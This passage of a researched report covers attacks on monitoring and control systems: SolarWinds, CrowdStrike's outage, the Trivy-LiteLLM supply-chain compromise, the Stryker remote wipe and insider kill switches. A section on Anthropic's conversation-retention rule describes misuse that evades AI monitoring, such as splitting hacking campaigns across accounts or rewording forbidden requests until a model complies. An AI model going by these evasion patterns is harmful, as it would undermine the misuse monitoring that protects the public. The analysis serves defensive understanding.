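Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, defended it. On 20 November 2025 the commission voted two to one to reverse the ruling and drop the proposed rules. Chairman Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted in favor, and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented.

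The new majority objected mainly on legal grounds. It held that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through rules adopted after public consultation, and that section 105 covers only a carrier's switching premises. It also noted that courts have read "interception" to mean capturing a message in transit, whereas much of what hackers steal is stored data. These objections have some merit, since the words "switching premises" are in the statute and the January commission did not invite public comment before it ruled.

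The majority's practical argument is less convincing. The majority called the January ruling an ineffective response and preferred cooperation with carriers, which had agreed to repair vulnerable equipment faster, review who could log in and share more information about attacks. But by the FCC's own account, Salt Typhoon got in through known and avoidable weaknesses, and the January ruling had told carriers to fix weaknesses of that kind. The two commissions wanted much the same repairs but disagreed over whether the FCC could compel carriers to make them. The industry associations described their members' efforts as voluntary.

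Carriers therefore entered 2026 without the broad security duty that the FCC had read into CALEA. They still had to control interceptions inside their switching premises, and publicly traded carriers had to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. Some states also required reasonable protection of customers' data. CISA had not yet finished a separate federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, which it expected to adopt in May 2026.

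## Monitoring and scanning software: SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Trivy

The law requires phone companies to keep a wiretap function, but most organisations choose to install monitoring software on their own computers. Network monitors warn staff when a server is about to run out of disk space, security software detects intruders on laptops, and vulnerability scanners check programs for known flaws before release. SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Trivy were leading products of these types, and each caused serious harm to organisations that relied on it.

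### Deep access, constant updates and wide use

Security software for Windows often runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the computer's memory and every other program. There it can detect malicious software that hides from ordinary programs, and it starts early enough that the malicious software cannot easily switch it off first. But a fault in the kernel stops the whole computer. Network monitors and scanners get their power from other kinds of access. A network monitor often holds passwords for the servers it checks, and a scanner may run on the system that stores a developer's publishing keys.

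These products also need frequent updates, because attackers keep changing their methods. Suppliers send the updates automatically, and customers usually install them without inspecting them. This means a supplier can protect all its customers within hours of discovering a new attack, but a faulty or malicious update reaches them just as quickly.

Organisations install monitors on nearly every machine because an intruder will look for one without a monitor. Wide use also helps the supplier, since an attack on one customer can provide a warning for the rest. But if a company runs the same product on its main and backup computers, one bad update can disable both.

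### SolarWinds and the 18,000 downloads

US government agencies and large companies used Orion, a set of SolarWinds products, to monitor the health of their networks. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' systems by about January 2019. That October they tested whether they could insert code into Orion, and between March and June 2020 they put a back door into updates that SolarWinds sent to customers. According to SolarWinds, the intruders altered the product only while an automated system was assembling it, and left the stored source code unchanged. A programmer reviewing the source code would therefore not have found the back door.

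Krebs on Security (2020) reported that about 33,000 organisations used Orion and up to 18,000 downloaded an altered version. About five months after the discovery, SolarWinds said that fewer than 100 organisations had been hacked, though some news reports gave the number as 18,000. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on a server with no internet connection, where the back door could not contact the intruders. The intruders followed up on very few of the rest.

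SolarWinds had an interest in a low estimate, and it based its estimate on a sample of internet traffic records. But US investigators had independently reached a similar conclusion. In a joint statement with other agencies, CISA (2021) said the intruders had gone further into the systems of far fewer than 18,000 customers, including fewer than ten federal agencies.

Fewer than one in 180 of the organisations that downloaded the update were therefore hacked, but many of the others escaped because the intruders chose not to enter their networks, rather than because of their own defences. The agencies described the campaign as intelligence gathering, and spies who enter fewer networks are less likely to be noticed. The United States and other governments attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to SecurityWeek, but Russia denied any connection. An attacker seeking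 disruption could have used the same back door against thousands of organisations at once.

The campaign went unnoticed for almost nine months. FireEye, the security company that had investigated the Petro Rabigh case, uncovered it while looking into a theft from its own network. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, later said the first clue was a second phone registered to an employee's login. Security staff asked the employee about the phone instead of assuming it was new. FireEye disclosed its own breach on 8 December 2020, and SolarWinds acknowledged the altered updates five days later.

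The US Department of Homeland Security ordered users to disconnect Orion, as Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. Disconnecting it cut off the back door but also left network staff without their usual monitor during an emergency. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with its own logins, and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three.

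### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike, another US security company, caused a much more visible failure without an attacker. Its Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows sensors a small update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. Computers that received the update crashed, and because the sensor loads early in startup, many crashed every time they restarted.

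Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other organisations that the public depends on.

The update failed because its rules used 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor looked for the last one, it read a part of memory that it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody caught the mistake because the program that checked updates before release was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 items, and earlier rules had never needed the last one.

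CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but affected computers often crashed again before they could receive a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online, which is within the normal weekly variation.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights, put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which disputes the claim. Both figures are rough, because Parametrix's comes from a model and Delta is a party to a lawsuit. Neither figure covers the smaller businesses and public services that also lost the use of their computers.

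CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) rejects some commentators' suggestion that attackers could have exploited the same flaw, arguing that nobody could have used it to gain extra privileges or run their own code. Even if that is right, the outage suggests what an intruder could do by taking control of the update system. CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of machines in little more than an hour, and an intruder with the same access could have chosen the timing and made recovery harder.

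CrowdStrike says this scenario cannot recur. It made the sensor check how many items it has, widened its testing and began to release such updates in stages. It also gave customers more control over when these updates arrive. Before the outage, customers could delay new versions of the sensor program but not these smaller updates.

CrowdStrike also promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel. In June 2025 Microsoft announced an early trial of Windows changes that let security products run outside the kernel, and said that security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually. It also introduced a recovery feature that lets a computer fetch a repair when it cannot start normally. Moving a monitor out of the kernel limits the damage from a crash, but it could also make it easier for malicious software that gets into the kernel to blind the monitor. Microsoft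 therefore has to give products outside the kernel enough information and protection to make up for the access they lose.

### From Trivy to AI developers' tools

Trivy is a free vulnerability scanner maintained by Aqua Security. Many developers set it to run automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers used these automatic scans to steal passwords and keys.

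In late February 2026 the attackers obtained a privileged credential from Trivy's publishing system. The maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so developers who had deliberately stayed with an older version received malicious code instead. The code stole credentials and then let the genuine scan run, so users saw the results they expected.

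Aqua Security says it discovered and first contained the attack about three hours after it began. The malicious scanner was available for a little over three hours, but the altered companion tool stayed available for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products, which it builds separately and updates from the free version only after a delay and a security review. On 26 March CISA added Trivy to its list of products under active attack and set a 9 April deadline for action, according to GCVE (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities.

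The European Commission was one victim. Its staff had received a malicious version of Trivy through normal updates, and on 19 March the attackers obtained a key to part of its cloud computing account. The Commission's security centre noticed unusual activity five days later. By then the attackers could have copied data belonging to up to 71 users of the service that hosts the EU's public websites. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages. A second criminal group published the data on 28 March. The websites kept running, and CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although they might have been able to do so with the key.

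The attack also reached LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI models from many companies. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of it, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the probable cause to a compromised copy of Trivy in their automated checks. That copy ran in an environment that also held the keys for publishing LiteLLM.

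Trivy could have checked LiteLLM's code equally well without access to the project's publishing keys, whereas Falcon at least has a functional reason to run in the kernel. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun to run security scans in a separate environment and to replace permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones. The project released a clean version on 30 March.

Further down the supply chain, Mercor confirmed a breach connected to LiteLLM. Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The concern was that the attackers had obtained personal data and details of how the AI companies train their models. Mercor told The Record that it was one of thousands of firms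 affected by the LiteLLM compromise, though it had some reason to emphasize how many others were affected.

Investigators blame a criminal group called TeamPCP, whose name appeared in the malicious code. Aqua Security noted that someone else could have planted the name, but thought the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the group alters a developer tool, steals its users' credentials, and then alters the tools those users publish. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the wider campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences between them. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

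### Whether to wait before updating

A customer who waited one day before installing anything new would have avoided CrowdStrike's faulty update, LiteLLM's malicious versions and the first malicious Trivy release. LiteLLM's developers now plan such a waiting period. A one-day wait would not have helped against SolarWinds' altered updates, which nobody recognised for months, or against the redirected labels on Trivy's companion tool. Aqua Security and CERT-EU advise developers to identify such tools by a code calculated from their exact contents, because an attacker who can redirect a label to different software cannot do the same with that code.

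Waiting is also risky. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, each day of delay gives them another day to exploit it. Waiting also helps only if someone else installs the update first and notices the problem. CERT-EU still tells organisations to keep their software up to date and scan it regularly. This is sensible, because giving up scanners would leave them exposed to the ordinary flaws that scanners find.

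### Monitoring records as a target

Intruders may also want the records that a monitor collects. Mixpanel, an analytics company, collected data for OpenAI on how developers used the website for its API, which lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. In November 2025 an intruder copied some of this data from Mixpanel's systems.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the intruder may have taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and account numbers. The intruder did not get conversations, passwords, payment details or API keys. OpenAI first described those affected as API users. In December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only asked its help centre a question. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel.

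The direct harm was modest, although a fraudster could use names and email addresses from real OpenAI accounts to write convincing messages. OpenAI had limited the damage by not sending Mixpanel any conversations. A company that monitors an AI model for misuse can't avoid handling conversations so easily, because they contain the evidence it needs.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers of AI companies have zero data retention agreements, under which the company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this for customers who wanted to use its new model Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, and began keeping their conversations for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements and gave customers no way to opt out. It changed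 nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

The argument for the rule is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. A spy or extortionist can divide a hacking campaign into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them across several accounts. Someone can also reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model complies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company must keep conversations for a while to detect such patterns. Retention can also protect customers, because a thief using a customer's stolen login may be detectable only by comparison with that customer's normal activity.

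Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse but doesn't say how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the data, so the size of the safety gain is hard to judge. Still, a competitor accepts the basic reasoning, which strengthens it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, even though OpenAI was trying to win customers in August 2026 by continuing to offer zero retention.

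The rule also created a privacy risk. Banks, hospitals and law firms put confidential material into their prompts, and the rule created a central store of it where there had been none. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. These measures mainly protect against curious or dishonest employees. An intruder who took over the storage might get around them, unless the customer held the encryption keys.

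Deleting conversations after 30 days helps against a quick theft, since an intruder who copied everything in one day would get only about a month of conversations, plus any that Anthropic had kept longer for an investigation or a legal order. It helps much less against an intruder who stays unnoticed for nine months, as the SolarWinds intruders did, because they could collect about ten months of conversations.

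Business customers objected, and both companies looked for a way to monitor conversations without holding them. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, searches for patterns in data that stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. In September Anthropic announced a similar system, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's automated monitor sends warnings directly to customers, who can keep the records in their own cloud accounts.

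Either design is safer than one central store, because a thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately. But the monitor still has to read many customers' data, so an intruder who captured it might gain much of the access that separate storage was meant to prevent. Sending warnings to the customer helps when someone has stolen a bank's login, because the bank will want to know. But a customer that is itself planning an attack will not report the warning, so Anthropic has to rely on its other safeguards, including the filters that check each request as it arrives.

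The retention requirement remained the default after the September announcement, though some reports said it had ended. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a minimum of 30 days for Fable 5 and its successors. Eligible organisations could use the Fable models with zero retention while they waited for the new system, but only for their own internal business applications. Anthropic could withdraw this arrangement.

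## Remote wipe: the attack on Stryker in March 2026

Besides security software, most large companies install a management program on their laptops and phones so that a small IT department can look after tens of thousands of devices remotely. On 11 March 2026, attackers used Stryker's management service to erase its employees' devices. Stryker is a Michigan manufacturer of surgical tools, artificial joints, hospital beds and defibrillators, with about 56,000 employees.

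### What a management console does

The attackers apparently used Microsoft Intune, which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes as a cloud service with one web-based console for monitoring and controlling devices wherever they are. A company usually enrols a work laptop in Intune before handing it over, while an employee who wants work email on a personal phone enrols it by installing an app and accepting the company's terms. Once a device is enrolled, administrators can use the console to require a passcode, install programs, check for updates and erase the device.

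The erase function exists because people lose laptops and phones or have them stolen. A salesperson who leaves a laptop in a taxi may leave behind contracts, patients' details and saved passwords. The IT department can send an erase command, which takes effect the next time the laptop goes online. A theft normally involves one laptop, but the console that sends the command can also erase every other device in the company.

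### The night of 11 March

*Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers erased nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, an average of about 440 a minute. It was 1 to 4 a.m. at the Michigan headquarters, when few people would have noticed a laptop restarting, but late afternoon and early evening in Sydney.

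In Ireland, Stryker's largest base outside the United States, the company sent home more than 5,000 workers, who used WhatsApp to find out when they could return. Some login pages displayed the logo of Handala, a hacking group that soon claimed the attack. Callers to the headquarters' media line heard a recorded message about a "building emergency". Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes a message to employees describing a severe global disruption to all laptops and systems that connected to the company's network.

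The same day, Stryker told investors in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that an attack had disrupted its "Microsoft environment" worldwide and that it did not know how long a full recovery would take. On 12 March, Stryker reported in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. By 15 March sales representatives were taking orders by hand where they could, and on 23 March the company was still restoring important production lines. Chief executive Kevin Lobo said in Stryker's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the company could not make products for almost three weeks and that its factories were fully operational as of the week of 1 April.

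The attack did not damage Stryker's medical devices. The company told hospitals that its defibrillators, beds and surgical robots were safe to use because they did not depend on its office network. Several of its online services for hospitals ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud, which the attack did not reach. This separation protected Stryker's customers in the way a well-isolated safety system protects a chemical plant, although it did not help them get new supplies.

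Stryker's public statements did not name Intune. The first reports that Intune was involved came from anonymous sources and from people on Reddit who said they worked for Stryker and had been told to uninstall it urgently. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency came close to confirming these reports in an alert (CISA, 2026) that warned of attacks on device-management systems, gave Stryker as the example and directed companies to new guidance on securing Intune. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert.

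### How many devices

Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 servers, computers and phones and to have forced Stryker's offices in 79 countries to close. The figure of nearly 80,000 comes from a single unnamed source, but it fits the other evidence better. Lobo told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops as well as phones, but gave no total. Eighty thousand devices would be about 1.4 per employee, compared with about 3.6 if Handala's figure were right. Stryker's website also listed employees in 61 countries, not 79.

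Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), a law firm's briefing, first attributes the higher number to Handala but later repeats it as fact. Handala attacks companies for publicity, so it has a reason to exaggerate. It also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, which Stryker's updates did not confirm. The updates said investigators had found no evidence that the attackers entered customers' or suppliers' systems, but the attackers could still have copied Stryker's own files.

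### Why security software had little to detect

Attackers who want to destroy data usually have to bring their own program to do it, called a wiper. In 2012, for example, a wiper called Shamoon erased data from more than 30,000 systems at Saudi Aramco. Security software has a fair chance of blocking a wiper, because it may match the file to one used in an earlier attack or detect an unfamiliar program overwriting documents.

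According to press reports, the erase command at Stryker came from the company's own console. The management program on each laptop received it as a genuine command through the normal channel and carried it out. Security software is supposed to allow such commands. Mishcon de Reya calls the attackers' method "living off the land", the security industry's term for using tools already in place and trusted.

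The number of commands was abnormal. An IT department might erase a few dozen devices on a busy day, but no ordinary loss or theft would require it to erase tens of thousands in one morning. A laptop cannot detect this pattern because it receives only its own command. Any limit or alarm has to be in the management service, which handles the commands for all devices.

On 23 March, Stryker reported that investigators had found a malicious file. The company had first said that the attack involved no malicious software, and many accounts describe it that way. The attackers had used the file to run commands that hid their activity, and it could not spread to other systems. Stryker did not say that the file had erased anything. The file might have given security software one chance to detect the intruders, but the update did not give the date they installed it. The US Justice Department called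 the incident a "destructive malware attack", without explaining why its description differed from Stryker's.

### Employees' own phones

The attack also erased employees' personal phones. An unnamed worker told the Irish Examiner that everyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone was affected. That was probably too broad, because it depends on how the phone was connected to the company. If an employee enrols the whole phone, the company can reset it, which deletes family photographs along with work email. In an unconfirmed Reddit post quoted by Zero Day, an employee in Australia reported losing all personal data on enrolled devices and being locked out of many accounts, because the phone had supplied the login codes.

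Intune can also be set to manage only the work apps on a phone and keep the company's data inside them, so the console can't erase anything else. The company then can't set rules for the whole phone or remove a document that someone has saved outside those apps. Mishcon de Reya recommends this arrangement where full enrolment isn't necessary, and advises employers to explain the risk to staff who do enrol. It seems a good choice for a phone that is mostly personal, because the company can still delete the data in the work apps if the phone goes missing.

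### Handala and Iran

Handala appeared in late 2023 and presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group. The security company Palo Alto Networks considers it one of several names used by Void Manticore, a hacking group tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The attack came less than two weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Handala described the attack as retaliation for a 28 February missile strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It also called Stryker a "Zionist-rooted corporation", which may refer to Stryker's 2019 purchase of the Israeli company OrthoSpace.

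On the day of the attack, Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed Iranian involvement. The Justice Department gave official support for the link to Iran on 19 March, when it announced that it had seized four websites. It said the Iranian ministry controlled them and had used one to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology company. The department did not name Stryker, but the date and description of the attack match. SecurityWeek took the announcement as confirmation that Handala and the ministry are connected.

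The evidence for that connection is stronger than the evidence for the details of the attack. The department linked the four sites to one another through Iranian internet addresses, shared pages for leaked data and similar methods. It listed the Stryker attack among hacks "conducted by the group", but its announcement did not identify who sent the erase commands or include charges against anyone. The State Department was offering up to $10 million for information about people who attack critical US infrastructure on behalf of foreign governments. Stryker referred only to the "purported threat actors" when it thanked the government for seizing the sites.

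### What CISA and Microsoft advised

In its alert of 18 March, CISA urged organisations to follow guidance that Microsoft had just released for Intune, and to apply the same principles to other companies' management products.

The first principle is to give each administrator only the permissions that the job requires. These permissions limit both what an administrator can do and which devices they can do it to. A technician who supports the Cork office, for instance, might be able to erase laptops in Cork but nowhere else. An intruder who took over that technician's account could still erase laptops, but only in that office.

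CISA also recommended that administrators log in with methods that a fake login page cannot defeat, and that organizations control more tightly when anyone can use privileged access. Its third recommendation was to require approval from a second administrator's account before Intune carries out a sensitive action such as erasing a device. The alert did not say which of these measures Stryker already had. Mishcon de Reya thinks a second approval would have significantly constrained the attackers, which is plausible but assumes that Stryker did not already require one.

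These measures make it harder to capture the console, but a company also needs a way to recover if someone does. Mishcon de Reya advises companies to keep backups that the management service cannot reach, and to rehearse a mass erasure. The recovery plan has to be available offline, because a mass erasure would also delete any copy stored on the laptops. The company may also be unable to rely on the console to set up replacement laptops until investigators are sure that the intruders have gone.

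### Delayed operations

The medical harm came from disruption to Stryker's supply chain. Becker's *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that staff in Boston had already prepared a man for hip surgery when they had to postpone it because a Stryker representative could not deliver a bone-graft kit. A child who needed a custom-made skull implant had to wait until April because the implant was stuck abroad. Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some custom-implant operations planned for the week of 16 March. Lobo later said that the company had also lost some urgent cases, partly because hospitals would not let its representatives in.

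Accounts conflict over whether the attack disrupted LIFENET, a Stryker system that ambulance crews use to send heart readings to hospitals before a patient arrives. Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* quotes a CNN report that the attack apparently had. Stryker said on 12 March that LIFENET was working normally, but that some hospitals and suppliers of patient-record software might have paused transmissions. The accounts may both be right, because some hospitals disconnected from Stryker's online services as a precaution, and ambulance crews could not send readings to those hospitals even though the system was running. The hospitals had reason to disconnect while the extent of the attack was unclear, but doing so could also delay treatment.

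### The cost to Stryker

Stryker did not publish a total for its losses. MedTech Dive reports that sales grew 2.6 per cent to $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after growing between 10 and nearly 12 per cent in every quarter of 2025. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that sales, excluding the effects of acquisitions and exchange rates, were about $317 million below analysts' expectations.

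That is much less than three weeks of normal sales, or about $1.4 billion for a company that sold $25 billion worth of products in 2025. Hospitals already had many implants in stock, so surgeons could keep using them while the factories were idle. Stryker also expected to recover most of the missing sales later in the year, because hospitals had only postponed some operations and the company had been unable to record some completed sales while its systems were down. Sales of beds and other made-to-order equipment would take longest to catch up.

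The second quarter supported this forecast. StockStory's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026) reports sales of $6.59 billion, up 9.4 per cent on a year earlier, and quotes Lobo on "significant progress" in the recovery. In the third quarter, sales rose 7.7 per cent to $6.5 billion, but net earnings fell 12.3 per cent to $753 million and the company missed its own targets, according to StockStory's *Why Stryker (SYK) stock is trading lower today* (2026). StockStory does not connect those results with the attack, and a summary by FN2, an earnings-analysis service, cites a slower market for hip and knee implants.

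## Insiders with access to a switch: the Austin car and Eaton cases

Unlike the attackers who erased Stryker's devices, insiders already have access to the company's systems. They include employees, contractors and, for practical purposes, former employees whose old knowledge or passwords still work. They know which servers matter most and which alarms their colleagues ignore, and much of what they do looks like ordinary work. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told The Stack, a technology news site, that an unusual download might be theft or an employee preparing to work offline on a long flight.

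Every safety mechanism has insiders, because people have to operate and maintain it. Monitoring them is difficult because many outside attackers now log in with stolen employee passwords. A company's records may show the same activity on an account whether an employee or an outside attacker is using it.

### The cars that would not start

Texas Auto Center, a dealer with four lots around Austin, sold cars on credit and fitted some of them with a remote deactivation device. If a buyer fell behind on payments, staff could log in to the WebTeck Plus website and send a command over a pager network that prevented the car from starting. They could also sound the horn to help repossession agents find a hidden car. The system could not stop a moving car, and its purpose was to protect the dealer's money rather than anyone's safety. It covered about 1,100 cars, according to Auto Finance News' *Starter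 Interrupt Nightmare*.

In February 2010 the dealer dismissed Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom ITBusiness.ca describes as a collection agent. Police said he then used a former colleague's password to disable starters and set off horns on more than 100 cars (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, Associated Press). The dealer had closed Ramos-Lopez's account, but the colleague's login still worked (*Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*, Infosecurity Magazine).

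The disruption lasted five days in the last week of February and ended when the dealer reset its employees' passwords, according to Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars*. Customers missed work, paid for tow trucks and disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. Since the middle of the month, staff had noticed strange changes in the business records, including the sale of a 2009 vehicle to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. When customers began to call, the dealer at first suspected mechanical faults, as the engineers at Petro Rabigh did after their first shutdown. Then employees found that someone had ordered $130,000 of parts and equipment from the maker of the devices.

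That company, Pay Technologies, changed all the passwords and gave the dealer a list of steps to reverse the commands. Its system had recorded the internet address used for the logins, which police traced to Ramos-Lopez's computer. They arrested him in mid-March and charged him with felony breach of computer security. The published accounts don't report a conviction, so his involvement is only alleged.

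If the police were right, this was a capture, because the person sending the commands had lost the right to send them. James Krueger, the president of Pay Technologies, objected to press reports that called Ramos-Lopez a hacker and described the incident as an "inside invasion". In F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010), Krueger said that dealers were responsible for managing their logins and that some gave theirs to hundreds of employees. Auto Finance News thought the incident raised doubts about the security of the system itself. Krueger had a product to defend, and the supplier could have done more. A supplier that knows hundreds of people share one password can require separate accounts, or a second proof of identity before anyone disables a car.

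### A hidden switch at Eaton

Davis Lu joined a company in Beachwood, Ohio, as a software developer in November 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice does not name the company, but The Record, citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as the power management firm Eaton. The main official account, the department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, says that Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access.

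By 4 August 2019 Lu had installed code that crashed servers and kept employees from logging in. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. Other code checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing employees' accounts, and would lock out every user if it was not. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

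When the company disabled the account on 9 September 2019, the code locked out thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice release cited above says the company had placed Lu on leave, while the department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says it had dismissed him. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, so leave seems more likely. On the day the company asked for his laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data from it. He had also searched for ways to hide running programs and delete files quickly, which prosecutors took as a sign that he meant to obstruct the colleagues trying to repair the damage.

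When prosecutors charged Lu in 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* reported a loss of "at least $5,000" and damage to ten or more computers. Those figures are thresholds in federal law for a felony charge, so they indicate little about the actual loss. By the time Lu was sentenced, the department was citing hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses, without an exact figure.

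In March 2025 a jury convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison. Weiner (2025) reports in *Former Eaton developer convicted for "kill switch" code activated upon his termination* that Lu had admitted writing some of the code and that the defence said it would appeal. On 21 August 2025 Judge Pamela Barker sentenced Lu to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and postponed the decision on restitution.

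Eaton had not asked for the code that prosecutors called a kill switch, and it protected nobody. No safety mechanism went wrong, so the case doesn't belong with attacks on shutdown controls, where the name has led people to file it. The case does show that a developer who can put software on a company's working servers can add a shutdown switch that nobody approved. The same access might let a developer change an approved one, for instance so that it no longer acts when it should. A list of the people who control a shutdown switch is therefore incomplete unless it includes those who can rewrite it as well as those authorised to press it.

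### Screenshots from CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike case is more recent and, from what is public, much less serious. On 21 November 2025 the company confirmed that it had dismissed a "suspicious insider" for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. CrowdStrike told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the dismissal happened in October, though some accounts date it to November. The company disclosed it only after the hacking collective Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted screenshots that reportedly showed internal CrowdStrike dashboards. Unit 42, the research team of rival company Palo Alto Networks, calls the person an employee, but CrowdStrike's word "insider" could also cover a contractor.

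The hackers said they had offered $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network and had received authentication cookies, small files that let a website recognize a user who has already logged in. According to Paganini (2025), in *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*, they also said that CrowdStrike cut off the insider's access before they could use it. CrowdStrike maintains that its systems were never compromised and has passed the case to law enforcement.

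Both sides agree that the insider did not get the hackers in. The only evidence for the payment and the cookies is the hackers' word, which deserves some caution because they also claimed to have entered CrowdStrike through another supplier, Gainsight, and CrowdStrike called that false. Screenshots alone do limited harm, but the hackers' interest in CrowdStrike is easy to understand, given how many computers its faulty update disabled in 2024. Published accounts do not suggest that this insider could send updates to customers.

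### When access should have ended

Texas Auto Center closed the departing employee's account, but it also needed to change every password he might have known. A Washington office made a similar mistake in 2015, in a case the U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted in Maryland. The company dismissed an IT worker named Stafford on 6 August and did not get its laptop back. That evening he tried and failed about ten times to get into the network, using his own login and a former co-worker's. Early on 8 August he got in with the co-worker's login and the company laptop. The company would have had a full day to change the password if anyone had acted on the failed attempts.

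Other employers had only hours or minutes to revoke a dismissed worker's access. A San Francisco bank dismissed a cloud engineer named Brody on 11 March 2020, and that evening he used an unreturned laptop to delete the bank's code repositories, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2023). He received two years in prison. On 18 February 2025, a Washington technology contractor dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. According to prosecutors cited by The Brew News, the company quickly blocked Sohaib's access but left Muneeb's account active for a few minutes, and Muneeb began deleting databases that belonged to US government departments. The brothers destroyed 96 of them, Information Age reports. A jury convicted Sohaib in 2026 on charges that carry up to 21 years in prison.

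Most employers would conclude that they should cut off an employee's access before the dismissal conversation, or at the latest during it. That has to include shared passwords, laptops and any session still logged in, because a cookie may keep working after the account is closed.

Eaton's experience complicates this advice because removing Lu's access set off the damage. Keeping his account fully active would hardly have been safer. The company found unauthorised code on a server when it investigated the August crash. If it did so before 9 September, it had good reason to remove Lu's ability to change its servers, then search them for anything else he had left, and only then disable his login. It could also have had someone ready to restore the other users' access.

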